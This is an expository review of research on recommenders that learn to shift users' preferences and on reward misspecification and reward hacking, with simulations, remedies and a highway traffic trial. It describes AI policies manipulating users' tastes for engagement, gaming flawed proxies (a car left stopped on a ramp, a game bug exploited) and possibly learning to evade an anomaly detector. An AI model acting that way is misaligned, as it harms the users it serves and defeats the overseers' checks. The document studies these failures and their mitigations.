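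If the user's tastes had stayed the same, two dramas would have received 0.8 clicks and two music videos 1.2. The logs show 1.3 clicks for the dramas because the user's taste had changed before the second click.

### User tampering in a simulated news feed

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use "user tampering" for a recommender's manipulation of people's opinions as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement. They analyse it with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. The intended route to reward runs from a recommendation to the user's recorded response. The diagram also contains this route:

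recommendation → user's hidden interests → later clicks → reward

An example of two students shows why the hidden interests belong in the diagram. Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The system has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics next. Designers can't remove the path through hidden interests by redesigning the state, because a learner with no record of users' responses would have nothing to learn from.

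Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering *learnable* if the route exists and influencing the user's interests would raise the expected reward. A recommender *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect interests. The long-horizon learner in the two-step example meets this definition because it would show music if dramas did not change the user's tastes.

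A simulation tested whether a learner would exploit tampering. The simulated feed recommended 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Five kinds of user had different chances of clicking on each source. After seeing an article from the opposing side, left-wing and right-wing users became more likely to click on their own side's articles. This rule simplifies a 2018 finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

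The learner used Q-learning, the table-based method from the pricing simulations. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which earned few clicks but made the users more partisan. For the rest of the session it showed mostly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't change the centrist user's tastes, so it recommended articles that matched them. It used the same strategy with four kinds of user that were not in its training.

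The strategy gained very little. A crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with the most successful source, earned a similar reward. A rough calculation suggests why. The most left-wing user in training starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article, so recommending 30 left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks. A learner that used 15 of those recommendations on right-wing articles, to raise that chance to the simulation's ceiling of 75%, would get about 13.

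Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training kept producing the polarising policy when a much safer one was almost as good. The small difference also suggests that an operator could forbid the behaviour and lose little, at least in this simulation. They chose basic Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. Companies are more likely to use a deep-learning version, which might not find that policy. The experiment shows that tampering can be the best policy, but not that a commercial recommender would learn it.

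An operator could also reward such influence directly. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) built on an earlier version of this work and trained simulated recommenders with rewards designed to polarise or depolarise their users. Sparr says the thesis isn't meant to prove that anyone does this now, or even that current methods would allow it.

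### Selection can restore a long horizon

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a short horizon is not always enough to remove the incentive. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. A recommender can cause one by driving some users away or by changing what the remaining users click on. The shift may be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes crashes rarer.

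Krueger and colleagues distinguish between having an incentive and learning to act on it. A recommender has an incentive to change its users if it would do better by changing them, but training it only for immediate reward (γ = 0) should keep it from learning to act on that incentive. They tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now and loses a whole point in the next round, so an agent trained only for immediate reward should always defect. With ordinary training, agents almost always did.

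Adding population-based training changed the result. This method trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, agents often cooperated, even though each one still learned with γ = 0. An agent that has been cooperating scores higher in the round when the method compares scores, so selection tends to keep it.

Even without selection, Q-learning with γ = 0 cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so its value estimates for the current move wrongly include the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

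Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with an ordinary classifier that predicts clicks. Seeing a story increased a user's interest in its topic, and people who disliked the top story came back less often. Selecting among 20 recommenders for accuracy improved their predictions, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Above an accuracy of about 60%, the recommenders trained with selection changed users more than equally accurate ones trained without it. The researchers programmed the simulated users to change, so the experiment is evidence only that selection can make the change larger.

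Companies also select among recommenders when they run A/B tests and keep the winner. Suppose two versions in the two-step example both have γ = 0, but one shows music first and the other shows dramas first because it overestimates their appeal. If the company counts only clicks on the first video, the music version wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If it counts clicks on both videos, the drama version wins by 1.3 to 1.2, and the company gives every user the version that changes tastes. Counting later clicks in the test therefore favors changing tastes, as a long planning horizon would, even though neither version plans ahead.

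This is an argument by analogy, because Krueger and colleagues did not study A/B tests at a company. Selection is probably weaker in those tests. Population-based training copies winners automatically and repeatedly, whereas engineers compare a few versions over days or weeks and can reject one they find distasteful. A small change in users' tastes might also be lost in the noise of the metric. But a large platform can repeat these tests for years, and the result can occur without anyone intending it.

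Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy, context swapping, which rotates learners among copies of the environment so that one learner's influence benefits the next. In an A/B test, this would mean moving users between versions every day. Swapping removed most of the cooperation in the game, but cooperation remained as high as 20% in one setting with only ten learners. Swapping did not work well in the news simulation. On a real service, it would also make good long-term effects harder to measure, because no version would keep its users long enough for an increase in their satisfaction to be attributed to it.

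### Predicting and penalising a preference shift

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating, before a recommender is launched, how it would change its users. They train a model on past recommendations and choices to infer how each user's preferences develop, then use it to simulate the same users under the new recommender. Inferring preferences requires an assumption about how they lead to choices, because the logs don't record preferences directly.

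Carroll and colleagues compare the predicted preferences with two baselines, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop with random recommendations. They call the second baseline "natural shifts" and treat it as an approximation to having no recommender. For each baseline, they estimate how much a user with those preferences would have engaged with the same items.

Adding these scores to the reward penalises a shift in taste. In the two-step example, with the original taste as the only baseline and the reward and the baseline score weighted equally, two dramas score 1.3 + 0.8 = 2.1 and two music videos score 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4. The long-horizon learner therefore no longer shifts the user's taste, and any weight above 0.25 on the baseline score would have the same effect.

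Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, who tended to adopt preferences they expected to be easier to satisfy. Some preferences also made users' choices more predictable, which allowed more engagement. The table gives average total scores for recommenders trained directly on these users.

| How the recommended items score | Short horizon | Long horizon | Short horizon, with penalty | Long horizon, with penalty |
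|---|---|---|---|---|
| By users' current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By their natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender raised engagement by 31%, but the items it recommended had no value when judged by users' initial preferences. The short-horizon recommender moved users in the same direction, but less. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender stayed much closer to both baselines.

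The penalty reduced engagement by 30% compared with the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. Engagement was also lower than with the unpenalised short-horizon recommender. Percentages from a simulation don't carry over to a real service, but a company that works for gains of less than 1%, as YouTube did, would probably resist a loss near 30%.

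The penalty also depends on the accuracy of the user model. When Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders on the learned model instead of the true simulated users, the penalised policy's estimated score was still higher than the unpenalised policy's. But the unpenalised policy's combined score was estimated at 7.17, compared with a true score of 3.36. The penalised policy's estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52. The model was therefore less accurate for the policy that changed users more, which is the one an operator would most need to be warned about.

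Natural shifts are also an odd baseline, because a random feed exposes people to things they would never have looked for and can itself change their tastes. The penalty covers any departure from the baselines, including one the user would welcome.

### Shorter horizons and objectives that ignore influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that shortening the horizon removes some incentives and creates others. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy videos to Bob, who doesn't want them. The first is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. The total is zero after two videos and positive from the third onwards, so over a long enough horizon the system gains by influencing him. Carroll and colleagues also prove, for a simple class of cases with an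 irreversible change, that a sufficiently long horizon makes the change optimal if average reward after it is higher than any policy could earn without it.

A short-horizon system chooses clickbait because a misleading headline earns a click now and reduces the reader's trust only later. A longer-horizon system may avoid it, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A company that shortens the horizon to stop its system from slowly changing users' tastes may therefore get more clickbait, and it also gives up useful long-term planning.

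*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes keeping the long horizon but ignoring any reward that comes through changed preferences. The learner evaluates an action as if the user's preferences had developed as they would have under some default action. If the default in the two-step example is to show music, the second drama counts as 0.4 clicks instead of 0.9, and two music videos beat two dramas by 1.2 to 0.8.

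This removes the incentive to change the user, but the user may change anyway. If the user began with a 65% chance of clicking on dramas, the learner would show a drama for its immediate appeal, and the chance would still rise to 90%. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for *stable* preferences, meaning those that a learner is unlikely to influence harmfully when it has no incentive to influence them. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but say that proving stability is an open problem.

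The method is also difficult to apply. An experiment can measure a recommendation's total effect on later clicks, but Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can't isolate the part that comes through changed preferences beyond a single step. Designers have to rely on a causal model of the user, and a wrong model could leave some of the incentive in place.

Another option is to estimate users' preferences once and reward the recommender for satisfying that estimate, regardless of how users respond. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that the estimate goes out of date. Someone who became interested in politics through friends would keep getting too few political articles, because the system would still be choosing articles for their old tastes.

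### Which changes are legitimate

People often value having their tastes changed. If the dramas in the two-step example were operas, the same numbers would fit a user who learned to love opera. Carroll and colleagues make the same point in their 2024 paper, where the mathematics of Bob's case could also fit influence that seems desirable. The rewards and probabilities alone may therefore not be enough to tell manipulation from help.

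The example of Alice shows why asking the user doesn't settle the matter. Alice tells an assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might soothe her worries about her health until she is happy with fast food. She would then approve of a change that would have horrified her at the start.

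Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count.

| What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction by the person's preferences at each moment | Rewards changing them to preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction by their final preferences | Permits any influence that the person ends up approving |
| Satisfaction by their initial preferences | Can lock in old preferences or make the person miserable |
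| Satisfaction by the preferences they would have had without the system | Gives up on improving them further, and may still reward influence |
| Satisfaction at each moment, with a ban on altering how preferences would naturally develop | Often leaves the system unable to do anything |
| Immediate satisfaction only | Still permits clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Satisfaction by one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Requires somebody to choose it, and can lead the person away from it |
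| A result at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Maximising engagement over a long horizon is closest to the first answer. The second resembles training chat assistants on ratings people give after reading a reply. A remedy based on initial preferences can also backfire. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

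The last answer is Carroll and colleagues' attempt to allow some influence without deciding which preferences are right. It would permit a recommendation that the opera-goer was glad of both before and after their tastes changed. In Bob's case it permits nothing, because his earlier and later preferences conflict on every conspiracy video. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single definition of the best policy can cover such cases, but note that people usually help each other acceptably without one.

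One can also judge a change by how it came about. Krueger and colleagues say they wouldn't want to prevent changes that result from good arguments or evidence. This standard seems closer to how people judge one another's influence. But a click log doesn't record whether someone was persuaded by a good argument or worn down by repetition. Users could also say in advance which changes they would welcome. Carroll and colleagues' framework can't yet represent such wishes directly, and they suggest adding them.

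### From simulated users to real ones

The simulations show how a recommender could learn to change its users, but their designers chose how easily users' tastes would move. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that they chose a setup in which reinforcement learning would manipulate preferences, and that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence happens in practice. In the two-step example, the long-horizon learner would leave the user alone if one drama raised the chance of a click to anything below 80%. Over ten videos, a lasting rise to 63% would be enough for the change to gain clicks overall. Whether a recommender learns to change its users therefore depends on how easily their tastes move and how far ahead it counts clicks.

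*SimUSER* (2025) simulates users with language models instead of hand-written rules. When a recommender showed 50 of these simulated users only action and horror films, they tended to rate those genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. The paper treats this as a reproduction of the exposure effect, people's tendency to like what they see often, and calls for further validation. The language model may only be imitating descriptions of the effect in its training data, so the result is weak evidence about how much a real person's taste would change.

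Real recommenders may also plan too weakly to find these strategies. YouTube's REINFORCE system looked only hours ahead, so its training would miss most of the benefit of a change in taste that took months. The system would also have to detect a small effect among millions of videos and many other influences on the user, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans' learner chose among only three sources. Selection through A/B tests avoids part of this difficulty, because a test can run for weeks and measure the combined effect of many recommendations.

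There is little evidence from real people. The brief 2025 experiments with slanted recommendations measured only views about policy, and tastes in entertainment may change more easily.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on a major short-video platform. The platform wanted to reduce unhealthy late-night use, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it boosted videos of celebrities telling viewers to get some rest. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% among users who received the boost, and their overall use rose by 2.18%. Their engagement stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

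Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to learn that those users liked them. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender then gave more weight to related videos. By this account, the campaign revealed a taste that users already had. This explanation requires the recommender to update on recent behaviour, but not to plan ahead.

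The experiment is good evidence that a brief change in what people watch can have a lasting effect on a real platform, even in the opposite direction from the one intended. It is less conclusive about whether tastes changed, because treated users may have watched more afterwards because their feeds suited them better, because they had come to like celebrity videos, or both. Luo and colleagues examine how the effects varied with users' earlier exposure to such videos, which helps to separate these explanations. A more direct test would show both groups the same random selection of videos after the campaign. The campaign probably changed tastes if treated users still chose more celebrity videos, and probably only revealed existing tastes if both groups chose alike.

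## Why a stronger optimiser can do worse, in theory and in traffic, 2020–2025

A recommender with a longer horizon can serve its users worse because it is better at maximising its reward, even if their tastes never change. When a reward leaves out something people value, a stronger optimiser may earn more reward by sacrificing more of what was left out.

### What happens when the reward omits something

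*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this claim. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources, such as users' attention. The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

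Suppose an app has two attributes, engagement e and well-being w, and its true value to people is e + w. Because attention is limited, w can be at most 10 − e²/10, so each extra point of engagement lowers the maximum possible well-being by more than the last. The proxy is engagement alone.

| Engagement (the proxy) | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
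| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |
| 30 | −80 | −50 |

The proxy and the true value rise together up to an engagement of 5, so an engineer who saw only those rows would think engagement was a fine proxy. Past 10, people are worse off than before the system started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every incomplete proxy ends this way under two conditions. First, increasing any attribute must eventually become either impossible or harmful overall. The example meets this condition because each additional point of engagement reduces well-being by more than the last. If each point instead reduced well-being by half a point, the true value would be 10 + e/2 and would keep rising. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If well-being could not drop below zero, the app would stop at an engagement of 10, with people no worse off than at the start.

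The theorem also assumes that optimisation never stops early. It doesn't locate the peak, so YouTube can't use it to determine whether another 0.85% of watch time lies before or after the peak.

One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant. In the example, this prevents all harm but also all benefit, because well-being starts at 10 and leaves no room for engagement. The constraints on cooling plants apply this remedy in practice, but they protect only what someone thought to list.

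Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At each stage the designer rewards the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the true value gained per unit of the shared resource. Here the sensitivity of engagement is 5/e and that of well-being is always 1, so the designer should reward engagement until it reaches 5 and then stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works if the system gives up omitted attributes only when doing so helps the rewarded ones, and if it changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Without the first assumption, the safest choice is to switch the system off immediately. The designer also has to know how much people currently value well-being, and the proxy often leaves well-being out because that is hard to measure.

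### The definition of a hackable reward

Skalse and colleagues' test of whether a proxy is safe to optimise covers any amount of optimisation. A proxy fails it, and is *hackable*, if there are two policies, A and B, for which

proxy return of B > proxy return of A, but true return of B < true return of A

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) summarises a finding by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy can pass the test only if it is equivalent to the true reward up to scaling.

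A small example shows why the requirement is so strict. Three policies have proxy returns of 0, 1 and 2 and true returns of 0, 1 and 3. Both measures rank the three policies in the same order, but the rankings can differ once a system is allowed to choose at random between policies. If it uses the best policy 49% of the time and the worst 51%, its proxy return is 0.98 and its true return is 1.47. Switching from this mixture to the middle policy raises the proxy return to 1 and lowers the true return to 1. This could not happen if the true returns were 0, 1 and 2, or any positive multiple of those.

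Almost every reward in a deployed system is therefore hackable, including one based on metered electricity use in a building whose occupants also want to be comfortable, so the definition of hackability is a poor guide for choosing between proxies. A harmful pair of policies may exist even if no training run finds it, and experiments are needed to determine whether stronger optimisers do find such policies.

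### Nine flawed proxies in four simulations

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested flawed rewards in four simulations. For each simulation, they wrote a true reward and at least one flawed proxy, trained policies on the proxy, and scored them on the true reward.

In the traffic simulation, a learned policy controls the acceleration of a few cars among simulated human drivers. In an epidemic simulation based on Austin, Texas, a policy raises, lowers or keeps the level of social distancing each day. In a medical simulation, a policy sets the insulin dose for a patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river.

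Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in the policies' neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

| Simulation | True objective | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short journeys, little acceleration | Acceleration counts too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Lane changes count too little | Yes | Yes |
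| Traffic | Same | Average speed replaces journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Balance of health, economic and political costs | Health counts too little | No | No |
| Epidemic | Same | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points and smooth movement | Smoothness counts too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Game score | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
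| Diabetes | Low cost of treatment | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

Larger networks did worse on the true reward for five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases, the proxy reward jumped, the true reward dropped and the policy began to behave differently, all over a small range of network sizes. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. Engineers therefore can't rely on the trend among smaller networks to predict what the next size up will do.

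Training time, precision of control and quality of information mattered as well as network size. In Riverraid, when the proxy reward gave too little weight to smoothness, longer training at first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true reward. In traffic, finer control of acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. More testing for infection gave the epidemic policy better information, but its true reward fell slightly.

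Some of these failures depend on which objective the researchers called the true one. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions without visible illness could cause unrest, but a health minister might prefer that policy. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit is worth at most about 4,200 extra units. That limit may be right for a patient who pays for everything, but a doctor would probably put health before cost, as Laidlaw and colleagues did when they made health the true reward and the cost of insulin part of the proxy.

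A flawed proxy can also be harmless. Pan and colleagues rewarded Riverraid policies for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks shot less but survived longer, and they passed enough checkpoints to score more points. A few policies instead exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the simulation kept running.

### Why the car stops before the merge

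The clearest failure occurs where a side road joins a highway. The true objective includes short average journey times, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learn to let the controlled car merge, which slows the highway slightly, while large networks keep it stopped on the ramp.

Suppose 20 cars are on the highway, one is on the ramp, and each has 2,700 metres to travel. If the ramp car merges, all 21 travel at 27 metres per second. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 30.

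| | Car merges | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 27 m/s | 28.6 m/s |
| Journey time on the highway | 100 s | 90 s |
| Journey time of the ramp car | 100 s | Grows for as long as it waits |

Stopping the ramp car raises the average speed because the other 20 cars gain more speed in total than it loses. Once the ramp car's journey passes 300 seconds, the average journey is longer than it would have been with a merge. A stopped car's speed can't fall below zero, but its journey time can grow without limit, so the two measures agree in ordinary traffic and diverge when a car is stuck.

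Pan and colleagues checked whether their proxies were simply bad by measuring how each one correlated with the true reward over 30 simulated runs. In most cases where true reward fell, the correlation was still positive and often strong. The exception was average speed in the merge, which correlated negatively with the true reward. A strong correlation in an existing system's logs is therefore weak evidence that it's safe to train a new system on the proxy.

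### Detecting a policy that has gone wrong

Even when the true reward is hard to measure, an operator might notice that a new policy behaves strangely. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, Polynomaly, for detecting such policies. A detector receives one *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable though not excellent, and must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic.

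Their detectors follow the unknown policy through a simulated run. At regular intervals, they compare the probabilities that the two policies would give to each action in the same situation. They then take either the average or the range of the differences over the run. The table shows how often a detector scores a problematic policy higher than an acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%.

| Flaw in the proxy | Policies tested (problematic) | Average difference, Jensen–Shannon measure | Average difference, Hellinger measure | Range of differences, Hellinger measure |
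|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured in one place | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed replaces journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The two that use the average scored close to chance on the stopped-car case, although a person watching the ramp would spot the problem at once. The samples are also tiny. Seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones give only 21 pairs to compare, so a score of 81% means that the detector ranked 17 of them correctly. One of the researchers labelled the policies from their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made the task easier than it would be for an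 operator.

Pan and colleagues suggest adding a detector to the training objective to steer policies away from unwanted behaviour. The policy would then also be optimising against the detector, and could learn to evade it as readily as it learned to stop the car.

### A hundred cars on a highway near Nashville

In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium put 100 partly automated cars into morning rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville to try to reduce stop-and-go waves. These waves form in dense traffic when one driver brakes, the next brakes a little harder, and cars further back stop for no visible reason. A car that leaves a larger gap can absorb the slowdown.

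*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes five days of highway tests in which more than 150 trained drivers followed two fixed routes. Some of the controllers tested came from mathematical models and others from machine learning. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes a separate system that learned to set speed limits on the same highway, and the 276 roadside cameras that track vehicles along 4.2 miles of it.

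Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, explain how they trained the learned controller. They wanted all the traffic to use less fuel. A single reward at the end of each run, equal to everyone's fuel economy, would have matched that aim but given the learner too little feedback. They instead scored every time step of the simulation, and the reward for the controller they deployed subtracts four costs:

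- the average fuel use of the controlled car and the human-driven cars behind it
- the size of the car's acceleration
- the squared difference between its speed and a target from a central speed planner
- a penalty for being too close to the car in front or too far behind it

A reward for saving fuel is flawed because a stationary car burns very little, as do the cars stuck behind it. Jang and colleagues say that the best solution for energy alone is "to simply come to a stop". They mention this as something to design against, not as something a controller did. Pan and colleagues' larger networks learned this behaviour from a reward for speed.

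The warning concerns an earlier controller that set the car's acceleration directly, which the team did not deploy. In the simulator, one override forced the car to brake if it was within six seconds of a collision. Another forced it to accelerate if the gap ahead exceeded 120 metres or six seconds of travel, whichever was longer. A car that stopped while its leader drove on would therefore have to move again once the gap exceeded 120 metres.

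The braking rule overestimates the car's own speed by design. In theory, two cars both travelling at 30 metres per second never collide, so an ordinary calculation would allow a gap of one metre. The rule treats the rear car as travelling at 35 metres per second, which requires a gap of 30 metres.

The earlier reward also penalised each use of an override, so that the policy would not come to depend on overrides, and penalised long gaps, measured in seconds. The gap penalty applied only above 1 metre per second, presumably because dividing by a speed near zero gives enormous values. A stationary car therefore incurred no gap penalty, and only the override and its penalty dealt with this case, which most needed preventing.

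The learner could also have exploited a realistic fuel model. In such a model, fuel use jumps at each gear change, and an optimiser can exploit one particular car's gearbox by constantly changing speed. The team replaced it with a smoothed model in which steady driving uses the least fuel. It is less accurate for any single car, but it rewards the behaviour they wanted in mixed traffic.

The deployed controller acted through the car's own adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and following distance. It combined two learned controllers, one for low speeds and one for high speeds. This table shows why it needed both, comparing simulations of the low-speed controller alone with simulations of the deployed combination when 4% of cars are automated.

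| Simulated traffic | Low-speed controller: fuel per mile | Low-speed controller: average speed | Deployed controller: fuel per mile | Deployed controller: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | −6.7% | +8.7% | −2.9% | +9.2% |
| Stop-and-go wave | −18.5% | −1.7% | −17.5% | −2.1% |
| Free-flowing | −25.1% | −27.5% | No change | +0.3% |

In free-flowing traffic there are no waves to smooth, and the low-speed controller saved fuel mainly by slowing everyone down, a mild version of coming to a stop. Most of the other candidates also reduced speed, by 12% to 22% with the same speed planner. Jang and colleagues avoided the problem by using the high-speed controller in free-flowing traffic, but lost nearly all the apparent saving.

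The measured result is less well documented. According to brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a post by the Berkeley researchers, the field tests suggest energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars, close to the simulated figure for stop-and-go waves. That figure covers only traffic near those cars, not the whole highway. The researchers presumably estimated fuel use from speed and acceleration, since cameras record movement. Traffic also varies from one morning to the next, so it is hard to isolate an effect from a single week.

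The trial is also weak evidence that learning was necessary. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that one car with a controller based on a mathematical model dissipated a traffic wave on the same highway during the same week. Jang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a circular track in which one car following a hand-written rule cut fuel use by 20% to 40% among about 20 human drivers.

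### Proxies that work only under ordinary behaviour

Average speed is a sensible measure of traffic as long as people drive normally, since hardly anyone stops on a ramp to keep highway traffic moving. Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of reward hacking on this observation. They start from a *base policy*, such as typical human driving, and call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy.

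Unlike Skalse and colleagues' test, this definition accepts imperfect proxies. It also excludes rewards that were never related to the goal, and it sets a clear threshold for failure, which is doing worse than the base policy the operator could have kept.

A hypothetical example shows how a strong correlation can break down. Under the base policy, traffic is slow half the time and fast half the time, except for one moment in a thousand when it is fast because a car is blocking the ramp.

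| Situation | Share of time under the base policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow traffic | 49.95% | −1 | −1 |
| Fast traffic | 49.95% | 1 | 1 |
| Fast traffic, ramp blocked | 0.1% | 3 | −10 |

A policy that maximises the proxy will keep the ramp blocked all the time and earn a true reward of −10, even though the correlation r is high, at 0.92.

Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to charge the new policy for spending its time differently from the base policy. Training maximises

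average proxy reward − λ√χ²

χ² measures how much the two policies differ. To calculate it, one squares the share of time the new policy spends in each situation, divides by the base policy's share, adds up the results and subtracts 1. The penalty's strength, λ, is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy times √(1 − r²), so a weaker correlation makes the penalty heavier.

| Policy | Proxy reward | Penalty | Proxy reward minus penalty | True reward |
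|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Always fast, ramp open | 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Always fast, ramp blocked | 3 | 12.38 | −9.38 | −10 |

Keeping the ramp open now scores highest. Blocking it incurs a huge penalty because the base policy almost never does so, whereas fast traffic is common under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy is larger than its penalty, its true reward must also be higher, but they can't guarantee that such a policy exists.

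A common alternative, used in training chatbots, penalises differences between the actions the two policies choose in each situation, but it can miss errors that build up. In the diabetes simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy is almost identical to it at each decision, but it makes 288 decisions a day, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty above also covers the situations a policy reaches, so it increases with this drift.

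Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty in three of Pan and colleagues' simulations. The figures below are true costs, so lower is better, and each column has its own scale.

| Training method | Traffic | Epidemic | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no further training | 2.28 | 12.26 | 72.6 |
| Proxy alone | 57.38 | 29.57 | 599.0 |
| Proxy with a penalty on different actions | 1.29 | 12.29 | 74.8 |
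| Proxy with a penalty on different situations and actions | 1.15 | 11.17 | 47.6 |
| True reward | 0.93 | 2.65 | 43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone was disastrous in all three environments. With the penalty on situations and actions, the policy achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy in traffic and diabetes, but only 11% in the epidemic. This may be because the best responses to the disease are very different from the base policy.

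These results are somewhat biased towards the remedy, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at its best penalty strength, judged by true reward. An operator who could measure true reward that well would have little need for a proxy. The strength can also be set with the formula for λ, but this requires an estimate of r. On the invented road, a sample of 300 moments would have a 74% chance of containing no blocked ramp. In such a sample, the proxy and the true reward would match perfectly, so the estimate of r would be 1 and the formula would set the penalty to zero. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* builds on the same framework and still takes r as given.

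Some live systems already stay close to an older policy for other reasons. Facebook's notification controller kept its mix of sent and dropped messages close to the previous system's. This constraint resembles the weaker penalty on actions and wouldn't detect a slow change in the people receiving the messages.

Staying close to the base policy also has a drawback when that policy causes the problem. Ordinary human driving creates stop-and-go waves, and the cars with learned controllers in Jang and colleagues' simulations smoothed them by leaving larger gaps than the simulated human drivers did. Zhe Fu, a member of the team, trained a controller to imitate a hand-designed one instead of human drivers, because human drivers often add to congestion. In simulation, Fu's controller saved 14.5% of energy, compared with 16.6% for the one it imitated.

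### How much carries over from the simulations

The merge result in Pan and colleagues' simulation depends on drivers who obey a simple formula for following the car ahead. On a real ramp, people behind a stopped car would honk, drive around it or call the police. The operator would hear about it within minutes and would not keep the policy deployed for long. A reward that gradually reduces something nobody monitors would be less striking in a simulation, but it could do harm for years.

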